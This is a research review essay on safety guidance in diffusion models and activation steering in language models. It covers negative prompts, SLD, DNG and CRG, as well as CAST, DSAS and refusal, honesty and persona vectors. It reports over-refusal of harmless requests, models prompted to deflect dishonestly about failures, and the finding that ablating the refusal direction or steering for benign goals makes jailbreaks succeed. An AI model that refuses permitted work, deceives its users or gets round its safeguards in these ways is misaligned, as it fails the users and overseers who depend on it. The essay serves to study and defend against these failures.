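A schedule fixes the timing of a push before the output is known. To keep out unwanted content, such as nudity in an image or insults in a reply, a method can instead push only when that content is appearing. Image researchers developed this idea in response to problems with negative prompts.

### Negative prompts

Text-to-image models handle the word "without" badly. Koulischer, Deleu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models*, give the example of a prompt for a gentleman from the 1800s without a moustache, which almost always produces a moustache. Users therefore put "a mustache" in a separate negative prompt, c₋, and the sampler pushes away from it. One common form of this negative guidance is

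ε̃ = ε(xₜ, c) − λ · [ε(xₜ, c₋) − ε(xₜ)]

The bracketed term is the change the unwanted prompt causes, and λ sets how strongly the rule pushes away from it. The rule is classifier-free guidance with the sign reversed.

The problem with reversing the sign is that the push is weak near the unwanted content and grows with distance from it. This happens because guidance towards malamutes, for example, is strong when the image looks nothing like a malamute and fades as it comes to resemble one. Suppose each image is a single number x, unwanted images form a bell curve around 0 with standard deviation 1, and all images together form one around 0 with standard deviation 2. Near the end of sampling, the push away from the unwanted images is 0.75 · λ · x. An image at 4, which is clearly acceptable, gets four times the push of an image at 1. If λ is above one third, the push outweighs the model's pull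 towards ordinary images, and samples drift outwards without limit. Koulischer and colleagues caution that a failure this stark in one dimension need not occur in high-dimensional images.

Steering away from something also leaves open what will replace it. *VLM-Guided Adaptive Negative Prompting for Creative Generation* (2025) uses this to produce unusual designs by accumulating negative prompts. In a safety system it is a drawback, because the developer hasn't specified what the model should do instead.

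A negative prompt can create the object it names. In *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024) tracked which parts of the image each prompt word attended to during 30 steps of Stable Diffusion 2. In one example, "glasses" attended to a woman's face within the first four steps when it was in the ordinary prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt, because the face had to appear first. When they applied "glasses" as a negative prompt only in the first three steps, the image contained glasses, although the same starting noise produced none without a negative prompt.

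Ban and colleagues' explanation is that subtracting a tower-shaped pattern from a plain background leaves a tower-shaped mark, just as adding one does, and later steps can turn the mark into a tower. Starting the push too late also fails. In another example, the negative prompt didn't attend to the unwanted object until step 8, when the object was nearly complete, and only fine details changed. They recommend starting in the middle of sampling, once the object has begun to form.

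Newer models have similar trouble. Rodríguez and colleagues show Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Diffusion 3 drawing a pink elephant despite a negative prompt against it. The main prompt also named the animal, because it stated that no pink elephant could be seen. These are selected failures, so they don't show how often negative prompts fail.

### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, made the push selective. Their method (SLD) uses a fixed list S of 20 unwanted concepts, from hate to nudity, and adds a safety term to ordinary guidance:

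ε̃ = ε(xₜ) + γ · [ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ) − μ · (ε(xₜ, S) − ε(xₜ))]

The factor μ has a separate value for each number in the predicted noise. If the user's prediction minus the unsafe prediction is below a threshold, μ grows with the size of the difference, up to a maximum of 1. Otherwise, μ is 0.

This is a crude test for unsafe content because it uses the signed difference between the two predictions. With a threshold of 0.01 and an unsafe prediction of 0.32, a prediction of 0.50 for the user's prompt gets no push, while one of 0.30 does. A prediction of −0.40 also gets a push, even though it is the furthest of the three from the unsafe prediction.

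SLD also applies the safety term only after a warm-up period, so that the composition can form first. A momentum term accumulates the push from earlier steps, including those in the warm-up, which strengthens the correction where unsafe content persists.

Schramowski and colleagues tested SLD on 4,703 prompts written by real users, generating ten images per prompt. Only 1.5% of the prompts were toxic as text, so a filter for offensive words would have missed most of the problem. Two image classifiers flagged inappropriate images.

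| Setting | Threshold | Warm-up steps | Images flagged | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety method | – | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Negative prompt | – | – | 18% | – |
| SLD, weak | 0 | 15 | 29% | 15.8 |
| SLD, medium | 0.01 | 10 | 19% | 16.9 |
| SLD, strong | 0.025 | 7 | 13% | 18.3 |
| SLD, maximum | 1.0 | 0 | 9% | 18.8 |

The classifiers' false-positive rate was also about 9%, so many of the images flagged at the maximum setting were probably harmless. FID rose by up to 30%, but in a user study about 63% of judgements rated the SLD image at least as good as the original. The medium setting removed about as much unwanted content as a plain negative prompt while changing the rest of the picture less.

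### Scaling the push by the evidence

Koulischer and colleagues derived a rule for how strong the push should be. If p is the probability that the image in progress belongs to the unwanted class, the sampler should draw images in proportion to p(x) · (1 − p). Taking the gradient of the logarithm gives dynamic negative guidance (DNG):

ε̃ = ε(xₜ) − λ₀ · [p / (1 − p)] · [ε(xₜ, c₋) − ε(xₜ)]

The new factor is the odds that the unwanted content is present, p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that it is present. The factor is about 0.01 when p = 0.01, 1 when p = 0.5 and 9 when p = 0.9, so the push nearly vanishes when the content is very unlikely to be present. With exact probabilities, this rule samples the right distribution in the paper's one-dimensional test, where a constant negative push fails completely.

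DNG estimates p without a separate classifier. After each step, it raises p if the new image is closer to the model's prediction with the unwanted prompt than to its prediction without it, and lowers p if the reverse is true. In tests that removed one class from a generator of small photographs (CIFAR10), DNG disturbed the remaining classes less than SLD or constant negative guidance did at high levels of removal.

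The paper also includes a small test on Stable Diffusion with five prompts. For "English breakfast", both DNG and a constant push removed the egg when the negative prompt named it. When the negative prompt was an unrelated skyline, DNG switched off, while the constant push still altered a teacup. The test didn't use an object detector to measure how reliably the unwanted objects disappeared.

Choi, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Removal Guidance*, object that the odds are too sensitive to errors near p = 1. If the true value is 0.98 and the estimate is 0.99, the factor is 99 instead of 49. They also argue that p is poorly defined for text prompts, because "everything except nudity" isn't a coherent class. Their method, CRG, replaces p with a score that compares squared distances:

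presence = ‖ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ)‖² − ‖ε(xₜ, c) − ε(xₜ, c₋)‖²

The full method weights this score and adds it up over the steps so far. If the total is below a threshold, CRG does nothing. Otherwise it computes the smallest push that would bring the total down to the threshold, then multiplies that push by a constant above 1 for extra safety.

Suppose the model predicts a single number, which is 0 without a prompt and 0.6 with the unwanted prompt. If the user's prompt gives 0.5, the presence score is 0.25 − 0.01 = 0.24. With a threshold of 0, the smallest sufficient push moves the prediction to 0.3, halfway between 0 and 0.6. If the user's prompt gives 0.1, the score is −0.24, so the prediction doesn't change. A constant push of 0.2 would also move 0.5 to 0.3, but it would needlessly move 0.1 to −0.1.

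Choi and colleagues compared the methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using three sets of prompts that other researchers had optimised to produce nudity despite safety measures. The table gives the percentage of images a classifier flagged. FID here compares each method's images for harmless prompts with images from the unmodified model, so it measures unnecessary change.

| Method | P4D | UnlearnAtk | MMA-Diffusion | FID, harmless prompts |
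|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 65.5 | 94.9 | – |
| SLD, maximum | 78.8 | 50.7 | 88.5 | 62.6 |
| Constant negative prompt | 33.8 | 18.3 | 45.3 | 51.7 |
| DNG | 22.5 | 18.3 | 13.9 | 56.0 |
| CRG | 2.6 | 5.9 | 16.4 | 36.1 |

SLD had worked well on ordinary users' prompts but gave little protection against these attacks. DNG also changed harmless images more than the constant push did, so an adaptive push doesn't guarantee fewer side effects. CRG's advantage on harmless images nearly disappeared on two newer models. On Stable Diffusion XL, its FID was 44.8, the same as a constant negative prompt's, but it still blocked more attacks.

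The signal that controls the strength of a push has to suit the push's purpose. *TrajCFG* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) sets the guidance scale separately at each location in an image or video, using stronger guidance, within fixed limits, where the direction of the guided prediction has turned more over recent steps. When the researchers added noise to real videos and measured the reconstruction error, weaker guidance than usual tended to help where the direction had barely turned, and stronger guidance where it had turned a lot. The method needs no extra passes through the network, and it raised the total score on a video benchmark by 0.30 to 0.75 points out of 100 over the best competing method on each of three models. But a turn in direction shows only that the prediction is changing, not whether the new content is safe, so this signal can improve quality but can't replace a detector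 of unsafe content.

### Subtraction, ablation and target values

Subtracting a steering vector in a language model is like using a constant negative prompt, because it pushes equally hard whether or not the unwanted behaviour is present. Suppressing a trait tends to damage text less than amplifying it, but subtraction can still overshoot.

The directional ablation of Arditi and colleagues avoids this by setting the component along the direction to zero. A third option moves the component to a chosen target value τ, so that ablation is the special case τ = 0:

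h′ = h + (τ − v̂ᵀh) · v̂

Suppose the first number in a hidden state measures hostility and averages 4 on hostile text and 1 on ordinary text. The steering vector is then (3, 0). In the table, we subtract the whole vector once and use a target of τ = 1.

| Hidden state | Subtraction | Ablation | Target value |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2), hostile | (1, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
| (1, 2), ordinary | (−2, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |
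| (0, 2), no hostile component | (−3, 2) | (0, 2) | (1, 2) |

In the last row there is nothing to remove, so ablation leaves the state alone, but subtraction moves it to −3, further from the ordinary average than hostile text is. In the middle row, ablation also changes a state that was already normal, because zero is not the ordinary value.

The target value corrects both errors but adds a small one by raising the last state from 0 to 1. A one-sided rule like activation capping, but with a maximum instead of a minimum, would avoid this. This rule would be the closest counterpart of CRG, which also leaves anything below its threshold unchanged.

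Affine concept editing, the method in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, uses the average activation on harmless text as its baseline and can then add a chosen amount of the behaviour. *COSMIC* (2025) explains that the baseline preserves harmless information that ablation would erase. Methods without a baseline sometimes made a model produce nonsense where the affine version steered it successfully. Researchers have also steered towards target values for honesty.

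### Steering only when a condition holds

A push towards refusal needs a separate test for when to apply it, because the aim is to add refusals to dangerous requests and not to harmless ones. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, use one vector to detect a kind of request and another to change the response. Their method, CAST, computes how closely the hidden state h lines up with a condition vector c:

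similarity = |cᵀh| / (‖c‖ · ‖h‖)

In practice, CAST also applies a non-linear function before comparing. If the result falls on the chosen side of a threshold, CAST adds the refusal vector as the model generates each token of the reply. It checks the condition only once, while the model processes the prompt.

They built the condition vector from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts and as many everyday instructions, then searched for the best layer and threshold. The test used 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones. The table shows the percentage of prompts refused without steering, with constant steering and with CAST.

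| Model | Harmful: none / constant / CAST | Harmless: none / constant / CAST |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 1.8B | 45.8 / 100 / 90.7 | 0 / 96.4 / 2.2 |
| Danube 3 | 46.2 / 77.1 / 69.8 | 0.6 / 46.0 / 1.8 |
| OLMo | 53.1 / 93.3 / 86.2 | 5.2 / 89.6 / 6.0 |
| Zephyr | 35.8 / 99.3 / 88.2 | 0.2 / 94.8 / 6.8 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 / 98.0 / 83.3 | 1.0 / 91.8 / 2.4 |
| Qwen 1.5 32B | 80.7 / 84.4 / 86.7 | 3.0 / 80.6 / 3.2 |
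| NeuralDaredevil | 25.8 / 99.1 / 83.3 | 2.4 / 98.6 / 3.0 |

Constant steering made most of these chatbots useless. Adding the condition fixed that, but in six of the seven models it also removed some of the refusals that constant steering had produced. In Hermes 2 Pro, refusals fell by about 15 points.

Even a low rate of false triggers matters when most requests are harmless. If Hermes 2 Pro received 10,000 requests and 1% were harmful, then at the rates in the table CAST would add 64 correct refusals and about 139 mistaken ones. The number of mistakes could be higher in practice, because the harmless test prompts were easy to tell apart from the harmful ones. For example, one was a request for two countries that use the euro. A question about how to kill a frozen computer process would be a harder test.

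CAST can also reverse the condition, so that a model refuses everything except, say, health questions. This worked better for topics that differ clearly from the others. The threshold must be found separately for each model, since useful values were between 0 and 0.1 for Hermes 2 Pro but between 0.4 and 0.6 for Zephyr.

### A gate for every token

CAST makes one yes-or-no choice for the whole reply. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, instead set the strength separately for each token and layer. Their method, DSAS, trains a small classifier at each steered layer to distinguish unwanted text from neutral text, and uses its output g, between 0 and 1, to scale the push. For an ordinary steering vector:

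h′ = h + g(h) · α · v

They trained the classifiers on just 32 toxic and 32 neutral sentences. They measured the toxicity of continuations, perplexity on Wikipedia text and accuracy on MMLU. For each method, they chose the strength that reduced toxicity most while raising perplexity by at most 5% and lowering MMLU by at most 3%. The table gives perplexity, and toxicity and MMLU accuracy as percentages.

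| Method | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5 / 13.7 / 60.8 | 18.5 / 14.8 / 53.1 | 29.4 / 10.7 / 74.2 |
| Difference of means | 13.7 / 14.3 / 60.0 | 4.5 / 15.5 / 51.8 | 14.2 / 11.1 / 73.1 |
| The same with DSAS | 8.6 / 14.2 / 59.8 | 3.5 / 14.8 / 51.8 | 9.8 / 11.0 / 73.0 |
| CAST | 11.5 / 14.3 / 59.1 | 14.1 / 14.8 / 53.1 | 11.1 / 11.1 / 74.3 |

DSAS reduced toxicity further with about the same loss of capability, because it allowed stronger steering where toxicity appeared. It slowed generation by about 2% to 6% compared with plain steering.

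One demonstration steered a model away from the topic of bananas and towards a refusal. Constant steering made the model continue an unrelated fairy tale with text about computer code, while with DSAS the continuation was still a story about an old man.

The same gate also worked in an image generator. Across six concepts, such as bananas and castles, constant steering blurred images with or without the concept, while DSAS mainly blurred images that contained it. DSAS usually couldn't confine the blur to the object itself. The generator makes a picture in a single denoising step, so the test doesn't show when a gated push should act during ordinary sampling, which takes many steps.

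### When the detector is wrong

Experiments in both fields support making the push depend on what is present. CAST and DSAS outperformed constant steering on the tasks they were built for, and CRG blocked more attacks than a constant negative prompt. However, the safety system then depends on a detector, which can trigger falsely and bring back the side effects of constant steering, or miss the unwanted behaviour and leave the system unprotected.

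These detectors are not very accurate. The DSAS gate correctly classified 76% to 80% of 600 comments outside its training data, half of them toxic. When Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues ran CAST on toxicity, its detector's F1 score, which falls with both missed detections and false triggers, was only 70% to 73%. The detector rarely triggered on Gemma 2, which explains why CAST barely changed toxicity or capability there.

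Adding noise to the DSAS training data made the gate fall back to about half strength everywhere, which the DSAS paper describes as a safe failure. That result applies to a detector that has learned nothing. An attacker would instead look for harmful requests that a working detector confidently scores as harmless, because the push would almost disappear for them. The image experiments included prompts optimised to get past safety measures, and even CRG let 16% of one set through. The CAST and DSAS experiments included no attacks aimed at the detector.

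Timing also causes errors. DNG starts with a weak push because noise hides the unwanted content early in sampling, but the image's composition forms in those same steps. CAST checks only the prompt, so it can miss an innocent-looking request that leads to a harmful answer. DSAS keeps checking as the model writes, but it can react only to signs that have already appeared in the hidden states.

One possible compromise is to keep a weak push on at all times and let the detector strengthen it. In the simplified language model of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the damage from a small push grows with the square of its strength, so a constant push at a fifth of full strength would do about 4% as much damage as the full push. Its benefit might also be small, because the effect of steering often follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first. An experimenter could test whether the compromise is worthwhile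 by comparing it with a push that stays off until the detector fires, using both disguised harmful requests and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

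## Refusal, honesty and persona control

An overguided picture looks wrong at a glance, but oversteered text can be harder to spot because what goes wrong depends on the behaviour being steered. A chatbot pushed too far towards refusal turns down harmless requests in fluent English. One pushed too far towards honesty can sound frank without being accurate, and one pushed too far into a persona can become a caricature that ignores the question.

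### One refusal direction or many

Arditi and colleagues found a single direction that controls refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they added their difference-of-means vector at its natural length, the models refused even harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, asked about the health benefits of yoga, replied that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the same direction makes models less likely to refuse dangerous requests, which is a risk for any model whose weights are public.

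*Minionese* (2026) reviews two revisions of this account. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that many directions can control refusal and that they form cones in the space of hidden states. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for harmfulness, which they read at the user's instruction, from a direction for refusal, which they read just after it. A model can therefore still represent a request as harmful when a jailbreak has stopped it from refusing. For a conditional method such as CAST, this suggests testing for harmfulness to decide when to steer, and using the refusal direction only for the steering itself.

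Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 refusal vectors in three chat models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. They built each vector from a different kind of request, such as hate speech, questions too incomplete to answer, or requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were nearly perpendicular.

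Yet all 11 vectors had nearly the same effect on which requests the models refused. Joad and colleagues tested them on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that each unsteered model handled exactly half of each group correctly. Strong steering made the models refuse almost everything, which again gave the right response to about half of the prompts. This alone is weak evidence that the vectors work alike, because any vectors look alike once a model refuses everything. The vector for incomplete questions is more informative because it only partly had this effect on Llama 3 8B. The model refused 65% of the harmful prompts and 70% of the harmless ones, so even here steering did not make it refuse harmful prompts more often than harmless ones.

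The choice of vector did affect how the models refused. Some vectors produced moral judgements or professional disclaimers, and others produced short expressions of confusion or reminders that the model is not human. Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to trace this variation to a core of features that all the vectors share, plus other features specific to a style or topic.

### When refusal overshoots

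A reply usually either refuses or doesn't, so the share of refusals should rise along an S-curve, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict for any steered concept. *Genesis Steering* reports results that fit this pattern for Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts from OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous. With one vector, the model refused 22% of the prompts at α = 2, 59% at α = 4, 99% at α = 6 and all of them at α = 8. None of these replies was degenerate or off-topic, so a coherence check would have missed the over-refusal. A different vector raised refusals more slowly, to 92% at α = 8, but 21% of the replies at that strength were degenerate.

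Lee and colleagues tested CAST on harmless prompts that were easy to tell apart from harmful ones. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) used a harder test in *PatchBench*. For each of four small chat models, they collected 50 harmful requests that the model had answered. They had another language model write 29 variations of each request. Nineteen keep the harmful aim but change the wording, language or spelling. Five keep the form of the request but make the aim harmless, and five reuse its alarming words in a harmless question.

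They compared constant steering and CAST with two other methods that adapt the push. AdaSteer scales the push by a signal of harmfulness. *AlphaSteer* (2025) learns a push that depends on the hidden state and is zero for any state in the space spanned by its harmless training prompts. Classifier-free guidance similarly changes nothing where the prompted and unprompted predictions agree.

The table gives the percentage of harmful requests refused, the percentage of harmless variations refused, and accuracy on MMLU.

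| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 / 1.4 / 66.5 | 32.2 / 0.8 / 62.0 | 31.2 / 2.9 / 68.3 | 18.2 / 1.2 / 58.4 |
| Constant | 95.6 / 33.2 / 45.7 | 89.9 / 36.8 / 40.4 | 88.4 / 52.2 / 62.1 | 87.1 / 71.6 / 41.2 |
| CAST | 82.5 / 17.6 / 63.1 | 67.5 / 8.6 / 60.8 | 81.5 / 29.2 / 68.2 | 58.5 / 23.2 / 57.9 |
| AdaSteer | 87.9 / 15.6 / 64.0 | 77.2 / 4.0 / 50.2 | 88.5 / 34.7 / 62.5 | 87.6 / 13.3 / 54.4 |
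| AlphaSteer | 92.5 / 5.8 / 61.6 | 73.2 / 4.2 / 51.7 | 87.7 / 26.2 / 65.8 | 65.8 / 5.2 / 48.2 |

CAST refused 9% to 29% of the harmless variations, compared with 2% to 7% of the easier prompts in Lee and colleagues' tests. The true rates may be slightly higher, because the classifier that labelled the replies missed more refusals than it falsely reported.

Converting the percentages to log-odds shows how selective each method was. In Qwen2.5 3B, constant steering raised the log-odds of refusal by about 3.5 for harmful requests and 3.6 for harmless ones. It made the model more reluctant to answer both kinds of request, and the model refused fewer harmless ones only because its refusal rate for them was much lower to begin with. CAST raised the log-odds more for harmless than for harmful requests in all four models. Only AlphaSteer raised them more for harmful requests in all four, and the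 difference in Mistral 7B was negligible. These comparisons are rough because the unsteered models refused only a handful of the harmless variations.

MMLU scores were a poor indicator of how often steered models refused harmless requests. In Llama 3.1 8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but increased refusals of harmless requests tenfold. In Mistral 7B, AlphaSteer rarely refused harmless requests but lost 10 points on MMLU. This is less favourable than the result in the *AlphaSteer* paper, which reports that the method largely preserves usefulness as steering strength increases. The MMLU questions may lie outside the space of the harmless training prompts, where AlphaSteer is not guaranteed to leave activations unchanged. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmless requests that AlphaSteer refused mostly resembled harmful ones in form rather than wording.

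### Restoring honesty and compassion

The most detailed recent test of honesty steering is in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, by Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues. In each scenario, the model is assigned a role and told that it has failed at something, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. A user then asks about the failure. The system prompt ends with an instruction either to report truthfully or to deflect.

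The researchers trained a linear classifier on the model's hidden states from 50 such scenarios and used its weights as the steering direction. This direction nearly matched the difference of means in Llama-3.3-70B, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94. In Qwen3.6-27B, the similarity was 0.80. They built a compassion vector in the same way from compassionate and dismissive replies to people in distress.

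They compared three rules. Let ρ be how far a hidden state extends along the direction. ρ has mean μ₊ and standard deviation σ₊ on honest replies, and mean μ₋ on dishonest ones. The classifier's boundary between the two groups is m.

- Steer-With-Fixed-Coefficient (SwFC) adds α · (μ₊ − μ₋) to ρ at every token.
- Steer-to-Target-Projection (StTP) sets ρ to μ₊ + α · σ₊, but only if ρ is below m.
- Steer-to-Mirror-Projection (StMP) adds 2α · (m − ρ), again only if ρ is below m. With α = 1, it reflects the state across the boundary.

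Suppose the honest average is 6, the dishonest average is 2 and the boundary is 4.

| Starting value of ρ | SwFC, α = 1 | StTP, α = 0 | StMP, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 |

SwFC pushes the last state well past the honest average, although it was already on the honest side. The other two leave it alone.

In practice, the best settings were much stronger than in this example. For honesty in Llama, they were α = 4 for SwFC and StMP and α = 36 for StTP. StTP's target was therefore 36 standard deviations beyond the honest average, where the standard deviation is for averages over whole replies, which vary less than single tokens. StTP and StMP thus limit which tokens they push more than how far they push them. Even so, their replies ended up only about a third as far along the honesty direction as SwFC's.

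The next table shows how well steering restored each trait when the system prompt told the model to be dishonest or dismissive. The first number is a judge model's score for the trait and the second is its score for coherence, both out of 100.

| Model and trait | Good prompt, unsteered | Bad prompt, unsteered | SwFC | StTP | StMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, honesty | 93 / 95 | 24 / 94 | 75 / 89 | 77 / 87 | 62 / 89 |
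| Llama, compassion | 81 / 94 | 25 / 88 | 78 / 87 | 75 / 91 | 71 / 95 |
| Qwen, honesty | 94 / 95 | 31 / 94 | 80 / 93 | 66 / 92 | 54 / 93 |
| Qwen, compassion | 83 / 95 | 20 / 91 | 71 / 95 | 77 / 95 | 78 / 95 |

All three methods recovered much of the trait, but none fully restored honesty. SwFC gave the most honest replies in Qwen, so restricting the push doesn't always improve control.

The restriction mainly protects other abilities. The unsteered Llama model scored 82.2% on MMLU. Compassion steering lowered this by about 7 points with SwFC and 4 with StTP, while StMP changed it by 0.1. Honesty steering lowered it by about 13 points with SwFC, 16 with StTP and 3 with StMP. The honesty boundary separates honest from dishonest reports of failures, and ordinary exam text fell near it or on its dishonest side. StTP therefore treated much of this text as dishonest and moved its activations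 all the way to the target. StMP did less damage because it only slightly pushes activations that are just below the boundary.

Steering only the reply was much less effective than steering both the prompt and the reply. In Llama, it gave honesty scores of 38 to 42, compared with 62 to 77 for steering both. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from changing how the model processes its instructions, which fits the success of Prefix Steering at the last token of the prompt.

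Some damage appeared only in long conversations. With SwFC, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a compassionate reply rose from about 4% to 18% over ten turns. It rose less with StTP and stayed stable with StMP. A developer who tests a coefficient only on single replies could therefore choose one that is too strong for a long chat.

### Honest-sounding text and missing knowledge

An honest answer matches what the model represents as true, so it can still be inaccurate. If a model has learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, its honest answer is wrong. An honesty vector can't correct this error because it contains no information about capitals. It comes from scenarios about other subjects and adds the same direction whatever the question. At best, it helps a model use knowledge it already has.

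The vector can also capture the style of its examples. In the training scenarios, every honest reply admits a fault and every dishonest one avoids doing so, so the difference between them may include a general readiness to confess. The test scenarios all contain a real failure too, so they can't show whether a steered model would admit to something it hadn't done. Asking the model about failures that never happened would be a simple control.

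Other results suggest that the vector changes more than style. The MASK benchmark tests whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, so it measures honesty separately from accuracy. Llama's share of honest answers rose from 53.6% to 77.1% with SwFC, 81.2% with StTP and 75.5% with StMP. The gains were largest on questions about facts the model knew or had been given.

Unhelpful answers can also score well for truthfulness. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *IDEEA* that a model that refuses every question gets a perfect truth score on TruthfulQA, so they also scored answers for informativeness. In Llama 2 7B, Inference-Time Intervention, an established method that steers selected attention heads, raised the truth rate from 93.7% to 95.7%. But the share of informative answers fell from 63.0% to 54.9%, and the combined score fell from 0.567 to 0.509.

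Wang and colleagues' breakdown of the answers doesn't support their explanation that this fall came from a rise in refusals. Refusals dropped from 36.5% to 30.6% of answers. The steered model instead became vaguer, with answers that were uninformative in other ways rising from 0.5% to 14.5%.

IDEEA chooses a steering direction for each input. At each steered attention head, it sorts the truthful and untruthful examples separately into two to six clusters, then pairs truthful clusters with untruthful ones to get one direction per pair. For a new input, one version uses the nearest cluster's direction, and another uses the direction most closely aligned with the current activation. The second version raised the combined score in Llama 2 7B to 0.785 and improved it in all six models tested. This is a step towards classifier-free guidance, although IDEEA can choose only from a short list of directions.

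### Exaggerated personas

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, built persona vectors using the method from Chen and colleagues' *Persona Vectors* (2025). For each of 50 behaviours, they wrote five prompts that call for the behaviour and five that call for its opposite or a neutral style. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 20 questions with each prompt and took the difference between the two sets' average hidden states at layer 15. GPT-4.1 then scored steered and prompted replies from 0 to 100 for how well they showed the behaviour.

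| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering worked as well as prompting when the target was a general tendency, but much worse when the target required knowledge. Bas and Novak conclude that a vector can shift the style of a reply but can't supply the facts of Marie Curie's life. The same limit applies to honesty vectors. More worrying for safety, some bad tendencies were among the easiest to amplify, and steering raised hallucination scores by more than 60 points over prompting.

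Steering severely damaged the replies. Mean coherence was 49.3 with steering and about 88 with prompting. Relevance to the user's question was 44.0 with steering and 78.6 and 82.4 for the two prompted models. These averages seem to cover all coefficients, including some at which coherence approached zero, so a carefully tuned vector should do better. As the coefficient grew, trait scores rose and then fell, while coherence and relevance fell throughout.

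Steering also affected coherence in other persona experiments. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the average coherence of steered replies from OLMo-3-7B ranged from about 56 to 71, depending on the kind of text used to build the vector. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that replies steered towards altruism became less coherent as steering strength increased. Capability benchmarks can miss this kind of damage, as Izawa and colleagues found with MMLU.

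Bas and Novak also found almost no correlation (−0.045) across the 50 behaviours between how well steering worked and the size of the gap between the positive and negative examples. Braun had found that steering is more reliable when the two groups overlap less. These results needn't conflict, because widely spread groups can overlap a lot even when the gap between them is large. More training examples did help, because they allowed stronger coefficients before quality collapsed.

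A persona exaggerated by steering resembles the exaggerated class features in guided images. In the formula by Pfrommer and colleagues, guidance strengthens whatever sets a class apart from the unprompted average. A persona vector likewise adds more of whatever set its positive examples apart, so its effect depends on the examples chosen. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* sorted evil replies by motive and found that in Apertus-8B, vectors built from dialogue brought out more sadism and wounded pride.

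Trait scores have a maximum, so this parallel has so far been inferred rather than measured. Bas and Novak also warn that GPT-4.1 may score a caricature higher than a subtle portrayal, which would hide the problem. The low relevance scores fit the prediction by Taimeskhanov and colleagues that a large push drowns out the prompt, whereas strong guidance only exaggerates it.

### Prompting as the alternative

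Prompting also did better than steering in *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of the two. *AXBENCH* tested 500 concepts at each of two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models, using the best of 14 steering strengths for each concept. On a scale from 0 to 2, prompting averaged 0.894, fine-tuning methods between 0.615 and 0.741, and difference-of-means steering 0.239. With every steering method, larger coefficients made the model follow the user's instruction less well.

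The same directions were much better at detecting concepts than at producing them. Wu and colleagues measured detection as the probability that a text with the concept scores higher than one without it. This probability was 0.942 for difference-of-means vectors, 0.940 for probe weights and 0.929 for a prompted model. Yet probe weights scored only 0.098 at steering. A persona or refusal vector could therefore be more useful for monitoring a model than for steering it.

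AxBench doesn't settle whether steering can match prompting for safety behaviours, because many of its concepts are topics or kinds of wording. Bas and Novak found that steering could match prompting for personality traits, and Zhu and Zhu found that Prefix Steering produced refusals more reliably than a written instruction. Herbster and colleagues attribute much of the weakness in earlier steering results to poor training examples and poorly chosen layers. Steering can also counteract a malicious system prompt, a use that prompting lacks.

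### Side effects on other safeguards

Steering one behaviour can change others, partly because their vectors overlap. *PERSONA* (2026) measured this for nervousness and carelessness, whose vectors have a correlation of 0.60. Steering towards nervousness raised the nervousness score by 83.8 points and the carelessness score by 15.4. The increase in carelessness was 18% of the increase in nervousness, much less than one might expect from the correlation.

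A small overlap with refusal could matter more, because a model near the steep part of its S-curve needs only a slight push to start complying. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that steering made jailbreaks succeed more often. It attributes this to steering rather than general damage, because accuracy on MMLU and a trivia test usually changed by less than 5 points. But for two of the six models, the change on MMLU reached 8.5 and 12.3 points, so general damage is harder to rule out there. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong et al., 2026) also reports that steering for benign purposes increases the risk of jailbreaks. A company that steers its chatbot to be more cheerful should therefore test its refusals again.

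Persona vectors applied together can interfere with each other. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) found that traits clashed only when steering could readily change both of them. Traits that a model showed by default stayed stable. The paper therefore argues that persona vectors are better for mapping what training has produced than for setting each trait like a slider.

Steering can also have useful side effects. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice, which made 40.7% of its replies to unrelated questions misaligned. Honesty steering raised the model's honesty on MASK from 46.2% to 79.4% with StTP and 74.6% with StMP, both higher than before the fine-tuning. It also reduced misaligned replies, but only to 24.2% with StTP and 20.8% with StMP.

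### Steering in safety evaluations

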